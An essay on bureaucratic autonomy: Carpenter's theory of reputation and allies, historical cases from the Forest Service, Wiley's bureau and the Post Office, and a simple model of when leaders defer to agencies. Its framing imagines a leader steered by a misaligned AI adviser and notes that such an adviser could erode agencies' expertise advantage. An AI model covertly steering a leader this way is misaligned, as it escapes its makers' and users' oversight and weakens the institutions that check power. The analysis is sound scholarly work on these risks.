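# Bureaucratic autonomy: how expertise, reputation and outside allies protect agencies from political leaders

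## What bureaucratic autonomy is and how it could restrain a captured leader

Bureaucratic autonomy is a government agency's ability to do what it wants and have politicians defer to it even when they would prefer something else. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, persuaded the House of Representatives to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own department, even though Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House and arguably the most powerful politician in the country, had fought the transfer. Pinchot had no power to direct how members voted, but much of the press believed his bureau knew more about forestry than anyone else, and his allies ranged from the Sierra Club to western ranchers' organizations.

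In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter asked why a few agencies get their way even though elected politicians hold most of the formal power over them. He argued that these agencies have leverage because they have a reputation for doing something nobody else can do, and allies outside government who would make trouble for a politician who crossed them.

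Reputation and friends would also stand in the way of a captured leader, meaning one who holds office lawfully but whose decisions another party steers. That party might be a foreign government or a financial backer. It might also be a misaligned AI adviser, an AI system with aims that its makers and users did not intend, on which a president or prime minister has come to rely. A captured leader's orders are legally valid and look like anyone else's. Officials who would refuse a usurper have no obvious ground for refusing, and most of them would never learn of the capture. So the restraint has to work without anyone recognizing what has happened, by making it costly for *any* leader to overrule an agency. (The price is that the same friction slows an honest leader with a fresh mandate.)

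Given enough years and a friendly legislature, a leader can probably remake almost any agency. But an agency that delays a captured leader by, say, eighteen months gives journalists, legislators and courts more time in which they may discover the capture. An election may also come in that time, and voters may remove the leader without knowing about the capture. Redirecting an agency is harder than halting it, because the agency has to pursue the new aim competently. A leader can stop tax audits by dismissing the auditors, but turning the audits on chosen opponents takes auditors who know how to do it and are willing to.

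### Autonomy, legal independence, discretion and capacity

Legal independence means protections set in law, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal or a separate budget. An agency can have it without autonomy. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads, was in principle outside party control, but Carpenter argues that it took orders from the dominant coalitions in Congress and could not plan. In 1913 Congress told it to value the railroads' assets and expected the job to take a decade, but even the crudest estimates did not appear until 1933. Pinchot's bureau had autonomy without legal independence, since it was part of an ordinary executive department.

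Discretion is the freedom of choice a statute leaves an agency. Carpenter considered it only a small part of autonomy because politicians grant it and can withdraw it. An autonomous agency can influence what discretion it is given, by helping to write the law or by winning the support of the law's backers.

Capacity is also distinct from autonomy. Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, define it as the likelihood that officials can take actions that produce the results they intend, whatever those results are. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, also treats capacity and autonomy as separate dimensions. An agency with high capacity and no autonomy would be the most useful kind to a captured leader, because it does difficult things well no matter who gives the instructions.

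Scholars disagree about how to define bureaucratic autonomy. Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama found that American administrative law and political science approach the subject very differently. In *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2023), they defined it as the degree of discretion that political superiors should grant to officials. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, object that this makes autonomy and discretion the same thing. In later work, Bersch and Fukuyama split the concept into independence, meaning freedom from politicians and their appointees, and discretion, meaning freedom from rules. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a brief from CDDRL, a Stanford research center, describes their 2018 survey of more than 3,200 Brazilian federal officials. The more independent the respondents thought their agency was, the better they thought it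 performed. For discretion, both too many rules and too few were associated with worse perceived performance. Because the same people rated both autonomy and performance, some of the pattern may reflect how content they were at work, but independence and discretion do seem to relate to performance differently.

Caughey and colleagues also object that Carpenter's definition requires the agency and the politicians to want different things, so an agency would lose its autonomy by persuading the politicians to agree with it. They prefer to ask whether the agency forms its goals through its own process, which *could* have produced different goals, and whether it has the means to carry them out. The opening definition meets most of this objection by treating autonomy as an ability, which an agency can have before anyone tests it. Under Caughey and colleagues' approach, an agency that defies the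 legislature because an industry controls it does not count as autonomous.

### A leader's levers

Bersch and Fukuyama identify five mechanisms of political control: procedures that limit an agency in advance, review of its decisions afterwards, appointment and promotion, removal, and ad hoc intervention. Money makes all of them more effective. Adding reorganization and information, a leader has roughly these levers:

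- Appointment. The leader chooses the people at the top and sometimes several layers below. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which began merit hiring in the US civil service, left the leading posts to the president and the Senate.
- Dismissal. Some officials serve at will, so that the leader may remove them at any time without giving a reason. Others have for-cause protection, a rule that permits dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, and that courts can narrow.
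- Budget. In Brazil, Caughey and colleagues note, the executive may release anything from none to all of the money that the legislature has allocated to an agency, with almost no legal consequence.
- Reorganization. The leader merges or splits agencies, or gives their work to a rival. The Interior Department lost the forests in this way.
- Orders and review. The leader tells the agency what to do, requires it to seek clearance, or overturns what it has done.
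- Control of information. The leader restricts what the agency may publish, or builds a channel around it. Persia once had its telegraph officials report events in the provinces to the Shah over the heads of the local authorities.

Which of these levers a leader can use alone differs by country. In the United States, several of them need Congress. Caughey and colleagues sort outside control into prevention, reversal and punishment. They point out that reversal takes time, and the agency's decision may have the force of law until then. Punishment works partly through fear, because officials who expect a budget cut may give way before anyone proposes one.

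### Why superiors defer to experts

The classic explanation for why political leaders defer to officials is that officials know more. Early in the twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, described the political master as "a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master was a parliament, a president, a king or even a people voting by referendum. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought that officials widen the gap on purpose by keeping what they know secret. He also thought that an absolute monarch was in a weaker position than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch hears only from officials, while the constitutional monarch can check what they say against public criticism.

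The same text contains the best argument against relying on expertise as a restraint. A bureaucracy, Weber wrote, "is easily made to work for anybody" who knows how to gain control of it. An enemy who occupies a country need only change the top officials, and the rest carry on, because everyone, including the enemy, has a vital interest in their doing so. When Bismarck resigned after years of reducing his ministers to dependence, he was surprised to see them go on running their offices as if nothing had happened. Weber also rejected the idea that being indispensable makes a group powerful, since slave economies could not do without slaves, who had no power. Expertise gives a leader a reason to keep the bureaucracy running, but it does not by itself give the experts a say in what the bureaucracy does.

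Francis Rourke, an American political scientist of the later twentieth century, named constituency support as a second source of agency power, alongside expertise. By this he meant the clients, legislators and members of the public who will speak up for an agency. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, sets out Rourke's scheme but uses it to explain autonomy instead of power. Rourke thought that specialization gives agencies a near-monopoly of the information that governing requires. Ellison's example is the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, whose rate studies and development plans few mayors or council members have the staff to check. As an example of constituency support, Ellison recalls that the public rallied to the Environmental Protection Agency when the Reagan administration cut its budget and staff, and the administration's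 initiatives were reversed. Rourke added leadership and organizational vitality (roughly, enthusiasm for the mission) to explain why some agencies make so much more of these resources than others.

Economists and political scientists have modeled the argument from knowledge as a problem of delegation, in which a superior decides how much to leave to a better-informed subordinate. These models commonly predict that superiors delegate more when they are less certain about the effects of policy, and that they delegate more to subordinates who share their aims, which is called the ally principle. A superior could instead ask the expert for the facts and then decide, but an expert with different aims has reason to slant the report. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed that a superior does better to hand over the decision than to rely on such reports, as long as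 the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

### A small model of deference

A simple model shows how expertise and outside support combine. A leader wants a policy outcome of 0, and an agency wants an outcome of b. The outcome equals the policy plus a shock, which represents everything that makes a policy turn out differently from its text. The shock has mean zero and variance V, and only the agency observes it. The leader's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 0.

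If the leader defers, the agency adjusts the policy to cancel the shock and gets exactly b, so the leader loses b². If the leader overrules the agency, the best choice without knowledge of the shock is a policy of 0. The outcome is then the shock itself, and the average loss is V. The leader also pays a political cost C, which the agency's reputation and allies impose. The leader therefore overrules only if

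b² > V + C.

V measures the expertise gap, the difference between what the agency and the leader know about a policy's effects. C measures how much the leader would lose by fighting the agency.

| b | V | C | Loss from deferring | Loss from overruling | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 | defers |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.00 | overrules |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.50 | defers |

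When b is 0.8, the agency doesn't need outside allies, because the leader would lose more by acting without its expertise than by accepting its aims. If b rises to 1.2, expertise alone no longer protects the agency, and the leader overrules it unless C exceeds 0.44.

Capture can be read as a move from the first row to the second. Suppose a leader's aims have long differed from an agency's by 0.8, and the leader has left the agency alone. An adviser now steers the leader toward an aim 0.4 further from the agency's. The agency is as expert as before, but it now survives only if it has allies, and it may not know whether it does because it may never have needed them.

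Capture could also change the other two terms. C is what the leader loses, mostly votes and legislative support, and the steering party may care about those only so far as it needs the leader in office. An adviser with its own expertise would shrink V, and a capable AI system might be such an adviser. V also protects an agency only against redirection, because someone who wants the agency to stop working doesn't need to understand its work.

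The levers fit into the same inequality. Appointing a sympathetic agency head brings b toward zero, provided that the staff follow. Dismissing the staff removes their knowledge along with their aims, so the leader still loses V. Building a rival source of advice lowers V directly, since a leader can judge an experiment without being able to run one. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, observes that American politicians have built such sources for years. Congress has its own research and audit offices, and under George W. Bush the White House office that reviews regulations hired scientists.

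In the main argument, Tai goes further and questions whether b is purely a drawback. If a drug company could take its evidence straight to Congress, and Congress would approve the drug on fairly weak evidence, the company would produce only weak evidence. If the company must first satisfy a regulator that is harder to convince, it runs better trials, and Congress makes a better decision than it could have made without the regulator, even if its members can read a clinical trial well. An agency whose preferences differ from the leader's in the right direction may be worth keeping for that reason alone.

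The model also assumes that the agency makes no mistakes. In Huber and McCarty's model, by contrast, the result of an official's action can miss its target by up to Ω in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones, and the variance is Ω²/6. If Ω is 1.5, errors add 0.375 to the loss from deferring. At b = 0.8 that loss becomes 1.015, just above V, so a leader who can find someone more reliable to carry out the policy will overrule the agency. Although an incompetent agency may be easy to bypass, it may also be very hard to redirect. In Huber and McCarty's model, the more error-prone officials are, the less a statute can change what they do, because their attempts to comply often fail and so benefit them less.

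A subtler weakness is that the model has the leader choose before seeing what the agency does. A leader who saw the agency's policy first, and knew b exactly, could infer the shock and correct for it, which would remove the agency's advantage. This inference works only because a single shock affects every possible policy equally. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly many results in the field depend on that assumption. Real expertise is often narrower. Knowing how one drug behaves at one dose may reveal little about another drug, and in that case a leader cannot infer the facts about the second by watching the agency act on the first. The inequality is a guide to which factors matter and in which direction, and its numbers are only illustrations.

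Even a leader who shares the agency's aims completely (b = 0) would not defer to it on everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a superior prefers to delegate in *every* possible decision only if she has what the paper calls total trust in the agent. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she comes to expect the same. Hardly any politician trusts any agency that much, so leaders who do defer usually do so only on particular subjects.

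### Carpenter's conditions

Carpenter gave three conditions for autonomy, which correspond fairly well to the terms of the model. First, the agency must have preferences distinct from those of politicians and organized interests. Otherwise, b is zero and there is nothing to defer to. Second, it must have organizational capacity, the ability to devise programs and make them work. Without that capacity, it has no basis for claiming to know better. Third, it must have political legitimacy, which is the source of most of C.

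An agency's legitimacy rests on its reputation. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define organizational reputation as a set of beliefs about an organization's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. These audiences, such as scientists, firms, legislators and the general public, may hold different beliefs about the same agency.

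Carpenter singled out two features that make such a reputation protective. Uniqueness is the belief that no one else can supply what the agency supplies. If politicians can easily find a good alternative, they don't need to put up with the agency's wishes. Multiplicity is support from several groups that do not share a party, a class or a single interest. An agency with supporters in only one party has little protection when that party's leader turns against it. If a single client dominates the agency's support, that client acquires a veto. Ellison's example is the federal Grazing Service, which depended on ranchers for both information and political backing and never managed to regulate grazing effectively.

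An agency that owes its strength to the leader can look powerful for decades and still offer no resistance if that leader is captured. Caughey and colleagues cite Schneider's work on national officials in Mexico and Brazil, whose appointment by the president shielded them from almost all outside pressure but gave them no independent strength against the president.

Carpenter's conditions for autonomy may not apply in other settings. They come from American domestic agencies between the Civil War and the New Deal, and Caughey and colleagues suspect that some of them describe how agencies won autonomy in that period rather than what autonomy requires anywhere. They also point to cases in which it did not last. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's reputation proved fragile. The Army's Corps of Topographical Engineers had some freedom in the early nineteenth century because few other institutions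 knew the American West, but lost it when the political climate changed. Carpenter also deliberately left out the military and the State Department, reasoning that the Constitution gives the president greater authority in foreign policy. This omission matters for the problem of a captured leader because it excludes the agencies with the most force at their disposal.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

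Autonomy is hard to observe because politicians never reverse or punish either an agency that always does what they want or one they dare not challenge. Caughey and colleagues, following earlier work, call this observational equivalence, and every method of studying autonomy has to address it.

Dated letters and memoranda in archives can establish that an agency wanted something first, that politicians opposed it, and that they later gave way. Carpenter collected more than fifty thousand pages of such documents. But one scholar can read the papers of only a few agencies. A long history of a single agency can follow its reputation through many presidents, but it cannot show whether that agency is typical. Researchers can check this with statistics on many agencies, but they then have to rely on stand-ins for autonomy, such as legal provisions or staff qualifications, and real autonomy often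 differs from what the law provides.

Central banks are easier to compare, since many countries have one and inflation is a common measure of their results. Bond and currency markets also react quickly when a leader threatens a central bank, which gives some indication of how much investors value its independence. Court rulings settle which powers a leader may lawfully use, but not whether the benefits of using them would outweigh the drawbacks.

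Records of actual takeover attempts bear most directly on speed. But leaders tend to attack where they expect to win, so these records probably make agencies look easier to take over than they are on average. Tests that compare AI systems with an agency's own experts bear on V, the part of the leader's calculation that a new adviser could change fastest, but they cannot measure C.

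## Archival evidence from three American departments, 1862 to 1928

Carpenter tested his explanation by comparing three American departments, Agriculture, the Post Office and Interior, from 1862 to 1928. In his account, Agriculture and the Post Office won autonomy in the Progressive Era, the decades of reform around 1910, but Interior never did. Besides the fifty thousand pages of documents, he used data on more than seven thousand civil servants, the files of the congressional committees that oversaw the departments, and the papers of presidents and members of Congress. Most earlier historians of the period had worked from roll-call votes, court decisions and presidential biographies, which are much easier to obtain but rarely show who drafted a law or what officials did with it afterwards.

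All three departments existed at least a generation before 1900, and nobody merged them or broke them up during the period. Their other traits don't fit the obvious explanations for why some gained more autonomy than others. Agriculture was the government's main scientific department, but postal officials had few scientific or professional credentials. Agriculture was also one of the smallest departments, while the Post Office was enormous. Interior had strong roots in the West and in rural communities, which should have won it rural support. Merit hiring doesn't explain the difference either, since the Pendleton Act left the top posts political and the government did not fully enforce it until 1920. Carpenter argues that Agriculture and the Post Office both had middle-level officials who built up their bureaus' reputations.

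Carpenter left out the military and the State Department partly because the president has a stronger constitutional position in foreign affairs. The army also changed during these years from a loose collection of state militias into a centralized organization, which makes it hard to treat as one department throughout. Studying only domestic agencies leaves fewer rival explanations to rule out. This is sensible research design, but it leaves a larger gap in the evidence on captured leaders than it might seem to, because most of the successes in the book are victories over Congress. Pinchot, for example, beat the Speaker of the House with President Theodore Roosevelt's support, and an agency that wins with the president's help may do badly against the president.

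### Forests and food

Pinchot's bureau had no forests at first because the Interior Department held the reserves. From 1898 his small division built its reputation by advising private landowners on managing their woodland. In 1903 Speaker Cannon called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud" on the House floor. Over the next two years, Pinchot worked through friends in science and the professions, publicized the bureau's work on a huge scale, and recruited the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Audubon Society and the National Board of Trade alongside the Sierra Club and the ranchers. In 1905, members of the Public Lands Committee who had applauded Cannon's speech and voted with him supported transferring the reserves to the bureau.

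Pinchot's next move is better evidence of autonomy than the vote itself. The bureau began charging loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the 1905 act had not provided for. One senator asked how Pinchot had acquired a right to legislate. By then the Forest Service was mailing more than nine million circulars a year, and another politician complained that Congress usually found out what the people wanted and then passed laws, whereas Pinchot did the reverse.

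Carpenter slightly overstates Congress's weakness when he writes that it could do little but stand by and watch. In 1907 western members attached a provision to the department's appropriation that barred new reserves in six states without an act of Congress. Roosevelt and Pinchot hurriedly reserved about 16 million more acres before Roosevelt signed the bill. The episode suggests that Pinchot's allies were better able to protect the bureau's existing holdings than its power to expand, and that he needed the president even to protect those holdings.

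Harvey Wiley, chief of the Agriculture Department's Chemistry Bureau, campaigned for about twenty years for a national law on the purity of food and drugs. In his best-known experiment, begun in 1902, he fed borax and other common preservatives to young volunteers, whom the newspapers named the Poison Squad, and recorded the effects. Wiley and his associates sent their results to Congress and lectured around the country, and by 1905 "Dr. Wiley" was a household name. More than a hundred organizations supported the bill, including groups with very little else in common: the American Medical Association, the Grange (a farmers' organization), the Women's Christian Temperance Union, state food officials and analytical chemists.

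Republican Congresses had voted the bill down in the late 1890s and early 1900s, with Cannon among its opponents. In 1906 their resistance collapsed as they lost one ally after another, and Congress passed an act that Wiley and his colleagues had written. Wiley's coalition was not solely responsible for the timing, because Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meatpackers, had appeared that February and caused a public outcry over food. But Wiley's bureau had a bill ready and the support of groups that could help pass it. The Food and Drug Administration grew out of the powers that the act created.

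### The Post Office

The Post Office began with a bad reputation. After 1883 it went three decades without a surplus, and by 1885 it was losing 17 cents on every dollar of revenue. When Postmaster General John Wanamaker proposed rural delivery, parcel post and a government telegraph in the early 1890s, Congress pointed to the deficit. The department's reformers therefore set out to cut costs first. *From Patronage to Policy* (Carpenter 1999) describes how they sent inspectors, many of them trained in the Railway Mail Service, to impose standard accounts, working hours and delivery schedules on local postmasters. The inspection force grew from just over 20 after the Civil War to more than 300 by 1909.

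In 36 of Iowa's larger post offices, delivery costs fell from 23 to 19 percent of receipts between 1896 and 1910. In Carpenter's regression on these offices, which controlled for workload, voting and turnout, each additional percentage point in the share of inspectors who were railway-trained was associated with about $93 less in annual costs per office. Much else changed in the same years, so the regression can't isolate the inspectors' effect, and Carpenter says that definitive evidence of the cause is impossible to obtain. The national postal deficit fell from 13.1 percent of revenue in 1897 to 2.3 percent in 1910, which removed the usual argument against giving the department new work.

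**Rural delivery.** Before the 1890s most farmers had to travel to town for their mail. Wanamaker tried free delivery in 46 communities in 1891, and *Rural Free Delivery* (Wells 2025) reports that revenue rose at 40 of them. *Postal Enterprise* (Kielbowicz 2000), a history written for the Postal Rate Commission, notes that this trial covered villages and small towns instead of farm roads. The decisive test came in Carroll County, Maryland, in 1899. August Machen, the superintendent of free delivery, closed 63 of the county's 94 post offices, ended 33 contract routes, and replaced them with four postal wagons and 26 carriers. Postal revenue in the county rose by 23 percent over the year, and the net cost was $236. Congress made rural delivery permanent in 1902, and by 1908 the service had 39,277 routes.

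Rural delivery also let the department get rid of country postmasters, who were mostly storekeepers with political appointments and were often important to their congressman's career. In 1901 Machen obtained a rule that each community with a new route had to lose at least one small post office. Carpenter sampled 132 post offices from one Iowa congressman's personal notebook and found that 49 had closed by 1908. An earlier study of another Iowa county had found only 3 closures among 42.

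The Post Office Department first proposed postal savings banks in 1873, and members of Congress introduced about eighty bills before one passed in 1910. The banking panic of 1907 gave supporters an opportunity. Postal officials presented the banks as a way to encourage thrift among workers and immigrants who distrusted private banks, and had the support of farm groups, journalists and welfare reformers. The service opened in 1911 with a trial at one office in each state and territory. By 1915 immigrants held 71.8 percent of the deposits.

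Carpenter presents this as a victory for the department and its allies over the bankers, but the terms of the act, as Kielbowicz describes them, suggest more of a compromise. Congress fixed the interest rate at 2 percent, about half what private banks could offer, limited each account to $500, and told the department to redeposit the money in local banks where it could. The American Bankers Association had committed a million dollars to stopping the bill, but eventually accepted postal savings as preferable to a government guarantee of bank deposits.

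Before parcel post began, rural carriers unofficially carried packages in their half-empty wagons until postal officials and Congress stopped them. This trial encouraged supporters of a full parcel service. The main farm organizations campaigned for it, while small-town shopkeepers fought it because they feared the mail-order houses. By 1912 all the major parties had endorsed it. Senator Jonathan Bourne of Oregon did most of the work of designing the law, which fits poorly with an account in which officials make policy.

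Still, the law gave the postmaster general a new power to change rates, weight limits and zones with the consent of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress had always set postage for every other class of mail. Within a year Albert Burleson, who took over the department in 1913, had cut rates and raised the weight limit sharply. Congress later took back some of this power. In 1950 it withheld Treasury money from the department until the postmaster general sought a rate increase, and in 1951 it reduced the weight limits itself.

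**Moral policing.** The Post Office's power over obscene mail began with the 1873 law that banned it, and Carpenter identifies postal officials as the main force behind that law. It is usually called the Comstock Act after Anthony Comstock, an anti-vice campaigner who enforced it as a postal inspector. Comstock repeatedly won extensions of his powers with the support of allies including prohibitionists, wealthy members of vice-suppression societies, and opponents of abortion in the American Medical Association. In Carpenter's judgment, the department became the most feared moral police force the country had yet known.

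After 1905, Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn this force on their political opponents, and postal officials refused. This episode is the closest in the book to the problem of a captured leader, because a sitting president tried and failed to redirect a powerful agency. It also shows that such protection can have a drawback, since the groups that made Comstock hard to use against Roosevelt's opponents also made him hard to stop when he prosecuted people for mailing information about contraception. Carpenter's conditions don't require an autonomous agency to do good, so anyone who wants agencies that can refuse a captured president has to accept that some will also refuse a well-meaning one.

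### Interior and the early commissions

Interior failed to build autonomy, although it seemed better placed to do so than either of the other departments. An 1879 law put it in charge of distributing billions of dollars in Civil War pensions to men and women of every class and in every state. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to spend at its discretion on irrigating the West. But the pension office followed the wishes of congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, the veterans' organization, and nobody responded when the department proposed to centralize the pension system. Its Reclamation Service squandered the irrigation money, and within about a decade Congress had subjected every project to outside review and tight spending controls.

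Millions of people received benefits through the Interior Department, but it had very few defenders. A veteran who received a pension probably felt grateful to the Republican Party or the Grand Army, which had fought for the money, and had no particular reason to care who ran the Pension Bureau. It is easy to count the people who receive something through an agency today, but that count is a poor guide to how many would defend it.

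The early independent commissions had the legal insulation that Interior lacked, but it did not help them much. Carpenter says that the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition, followed the dominant coalitions in Congress, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did. Besides valuing the railroads slowly, the Interstate Commerce Commission failed at a second large planning task, which was to draw up a national plan for merging them. Congress assigned it this task in 1920, and it adopted a plan only in 1929, after asking Congress three years in a row to relieve it of the task.

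But Carpenter may be too harsh in concluding that neither commission could plan or innovate. In 1912 the Interstate Commerce Commission rewrote the system of charges for express parcels, which had involved more than 600 million separate rates. It lowered and standardized the rates and set detailed rules for billing and routing. Kielbowicz cites the commission's leading historian, who thought this bolder than anything it ever did with the railroads. The express companies accepted the changes. Evidently a weak commission could make policy when the industry was unpopular, Congress had recently widened the commission's powers, and the companies feared a government takeover of their business.

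### Did Congress create rural delivery?

The most serious challenge to Carpenter's account concerns rural delivery. In *Congress and America's Political Development* (1999), the political scientists Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald argued that Republicans in Congress replaced country post offices with delivery routes because it helped them win elections. Carpenter's *State Building through Reputation Building* (2000) gave the credit to postal officials, and Kernell replied that Carpenter had mistaken ordinary delegation for autonomy.

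Kernell began with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to establish post offices. Congress had used that power in great detail, setting particular rural routes and helping to appoint the carriers (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2023). Wanamaker later called Congress the real boss of the department. The chronology also seemed to contradict Carpenter. Wanamaker's plans stalled after Democrats won the House in 1890. Then, for about three years, legislators pushed rural delivery on a department whose head did not want it. In 1893 Congress voted $10,000 for a trial on real farm routes, but the new postmaster general, Wilson Bissell, declined to run it. He declined again after Congress doubled the money. Congress doubled it once more, and in 1896 his successor reluctantly agreed.

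After the 1896 election, Republicans held the presidency and both houses, and everyone with influence wanted rural delivery. Kernell argued that Congress could therefore safely leave the details to the department. Machen required farmers to petition their member of Congress for a route, which Carpenter considers a brilliant way to pressure Congress. Kernell thought members must have been delighted with this rule, since they could take credit for new mailboxes while the Post Office took the blame for refusals. They may also have liked having the department close country post offices, because they did not have to dismiss the postmasters themselves.

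In terms of the earlier model, Kernell claims that b was close to zero, so Congress's deference is not evidence of the department's strength.

Carpenter replied in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that the farmers' petitions had not arisen independently of the department. Wanamaker had prompted them in 1891, and their number rose sharply only after Machen and a colleague published a call for them in 1898. Carpenter also argued that Bissell resisted because Congress had offered a trivial sum after Wanamaker asked for $6 million, so Congress was still the underlying obstacle. Bissell's own explanation fits this argument poorly. Kielbowicz records that he estimated rural delivery would cost at least $20 million and thought it wrong to burden the public with such an expense, so a larger appropriation is unlikely to have won him over.

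Several kinds of evidence could separate the two accounts, and some of it already exists:

- *Where the routes went.* By Kernell and McDonald's estimates, a new Republican member who had narrowly taken a seat from a Democrat and was running again could expect about seventeen routes in the district. A Democrat who had narrowly taken a seat from a Republican could expect one or two. Carpenter accepts that partisanship mattered but argues that the department also favored places with high literacy, where people sent more mail, and that these places tended to vote Republican anyway. That is true of the country as a whole. But literacy should not differ much between districts that each party barely won, and it can hardly explain why the estimate for the new Republican falls from seventeen to nine if the member was not seeking reelection.
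- *What happened when the department and a member disagreed.* Carpenter's archival work is strongest here. In 1900 Gilbert Haugen, a Republican congressman from Iowa, recommended routes for the towns of Calmar and Ossian. The department's agent found that they overlapped with another route and advised against them, and the department turned them down. Another agent refused to redraw a route for Haugen's friends, and told them that his orders did not allow it. The same agent also chose "active" and "strong" Republicans as carriers when Haugen expressed no preference, and told people on his rounds how hard Haugen was working for their routes. An agency can refuse one congressman and still serve that congressman's party.
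- *Who wanted the post offices closed.* Carpenter thinks that Congress had no financial reason to sacrifice loyal postmasters, because rural delivery was running a surplus by 1905. Wells reports that the national system cost far more than it brought in, and that the department's deficit jumped after 1902 and again in 1908. If so, members did have a financial reason. A letter from 1900 or 1901 showing who first proposed the closure rule would be worth more than either argument.
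- *What happened when power changed hands.* An autonomous department should have gone on placing routes by its own standards. Carpenter's reply mentions that appropriations hardly grew from 1908 to 1912, because Republicans had all the routes they wanted, and rose after 1912 because Democrats felt that they were owed some. This sits better with Kernell's account than with his own.

The evidence partly supports both sides. The department's trials of rural delivery created a constituency so quickly that, in Kielbowicz's judgment, Congress had to expand the service faster than it had planned, which is the mechanism Carpenter describes. But the party in power seems to have decided who benefited. Rural delivery is therefore a weaker case of autonomy than Pinchot's fees or the refusal to use Comstock against Roosevelt's opponents, because in both the agency clearly did something that powerful politicians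 did not want.

The Bissell years may be the most instructive part of the dispute for the case of a captured leader. According to Wells, officials below Bissell, especially Machen, kept supporting rural delivery. Their support didn't affect policy until Bissell left. One uninterested appointee at the top was enough to halt the program for years, even though Congress had funded it and the staff wanted to continue.

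### Protection for a person and for a bureau

Neither Pinchot nor Wiley kept his job for long after his victory. President William Howard Taft dismissed Pinchot in January 1910, after Pinchot publicly sided with officials who accused the Interior secretary, Richard Ballinger, of mishandling claims to coal land in Alaska. Henry Graves, an old colleague of Pinchot's, became chief forester, and the Forest Service kept control of the forests and remained in the Agriculture Department.

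The dismissal did hurt Taft, because the quarrel helped to turn Roosevelt against him and the split between the two men lost the Republicans the presidency in 1912. In the model's terms, C was large, but most of it came two years later and did not stop Taft from acting. The survival of the Forest Service does not prove that it could have resisted redirection. Taft wanted to remove an insubordinate official and then appointed someone who believed in much the same kind of forestry, whereas a captured leader would look for a successor who did not.

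Wiley's superiors weakened him more gradually. In 1908 Roosevelt approved a board of outside scientists under the chemist Ira Remsen to review the bureau's findings on food additives, and the board contradicted Wiley on one of the most important, the preservative sodium benzoate. The board was a rival source of expertise, which lowers V, and it directly challenged the belief that Wiley was unique. In 1911 officials in the department tried to force him out over the pay of an outside expert, but the public protested and Taft kept him. Wiley resigned the following year, tired of being overruled, and went to work for *Good Housekeeping*.

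Wiley's coalition saved him from dismissal, but it could not prevent his superiors from taking decisions away from him. Carpenter's claim that it defended the bureau at every turn after 1906 is therefore too strong. It is much harder to rally temperance campaigners and merchants against a scientific review board than against a dismissal, which is a single public event that a hundred organizations can protest in the same week.

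### How much three departments can establish

Carpenter's documents show that agencies can win this kind of autonomy. Pinchot and Wiley wanted something specific, powerful politicians publicly opposed it, and the politicians lost. The documents are weaker evidence that reputation and allies were the cause. With two successes and one failure, many other differences between the departments could account for the result, and Carpenter knew each outcome before he looked for its causes. The argument also risks being circular if the main sign that an agency had a protective reputation is that politicians deferred to it. The best safeguard is evidence of the reputation from before the victory, such as the press coverage of Pinchot's bureau before the 1905 vote.

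Comparing the successful departments' failures with their victories provides a further check, because it holds the department constant. The Post Office campaigned for decades to run the nation's telegraphs and later its telephones, which Wanamaker wanted as much as he wanted rural delivery. It never won permanent control of them, even after 1910, when its reputation was at its highest. Kielbowicz found that the victories over postal savings and parcel post stiffened the opposition, because they alarmed AT&T, the telephone company, which then worked harder to discredit government enterprise. He also found that Congress usually let the Post Office experiment with new ways of doing its existing job, such as carrying mail by ship or stagecoach, but guarded its own authority closely when the department wanted to offer a new service. This pattern is mildly encouraging for agencies that only need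 to continue their existing work.

In *Strengthening State Capacity*, the economists Aneja and Xu used records from more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905 to compare post offices that civil service reform reached earlier with those it reached later. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower unit costs, handled more mail per worker and lost fewer staff. This is much stronger evidence about cause than the Iowa regression, but it tests only the part of the argument about capacity. It suggests that elected politicians could make the Post Office more competent by passing a law, which fits Kernell's view that Congress delegated to the department once Congress could trust it to do the work.

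Nearly all the cases are also about agencies trying to gain something, which took them a long time. Pinchot needed about seven years from the first advice to landowners, rural delivery took eleven years from the first trial to a permanent law, and Wiley's campaign took twenty. Even the fastest of these campaigns lasted longer than a presidential term, so a captured leader would face whatever reputation and allies an agency already had when the capture happened.

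## A long case study of the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of Wiley's bureau, has had more than a century to build a reputation and find allies. It decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States, and Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) is an 800-page history of how it gained so much influence over medicines. Since January 2025, political leaders who distrust its staff have run the agency. This is a harder test of the theory than the agency's earlier history, because Carpenter already knew how that history had turned out.

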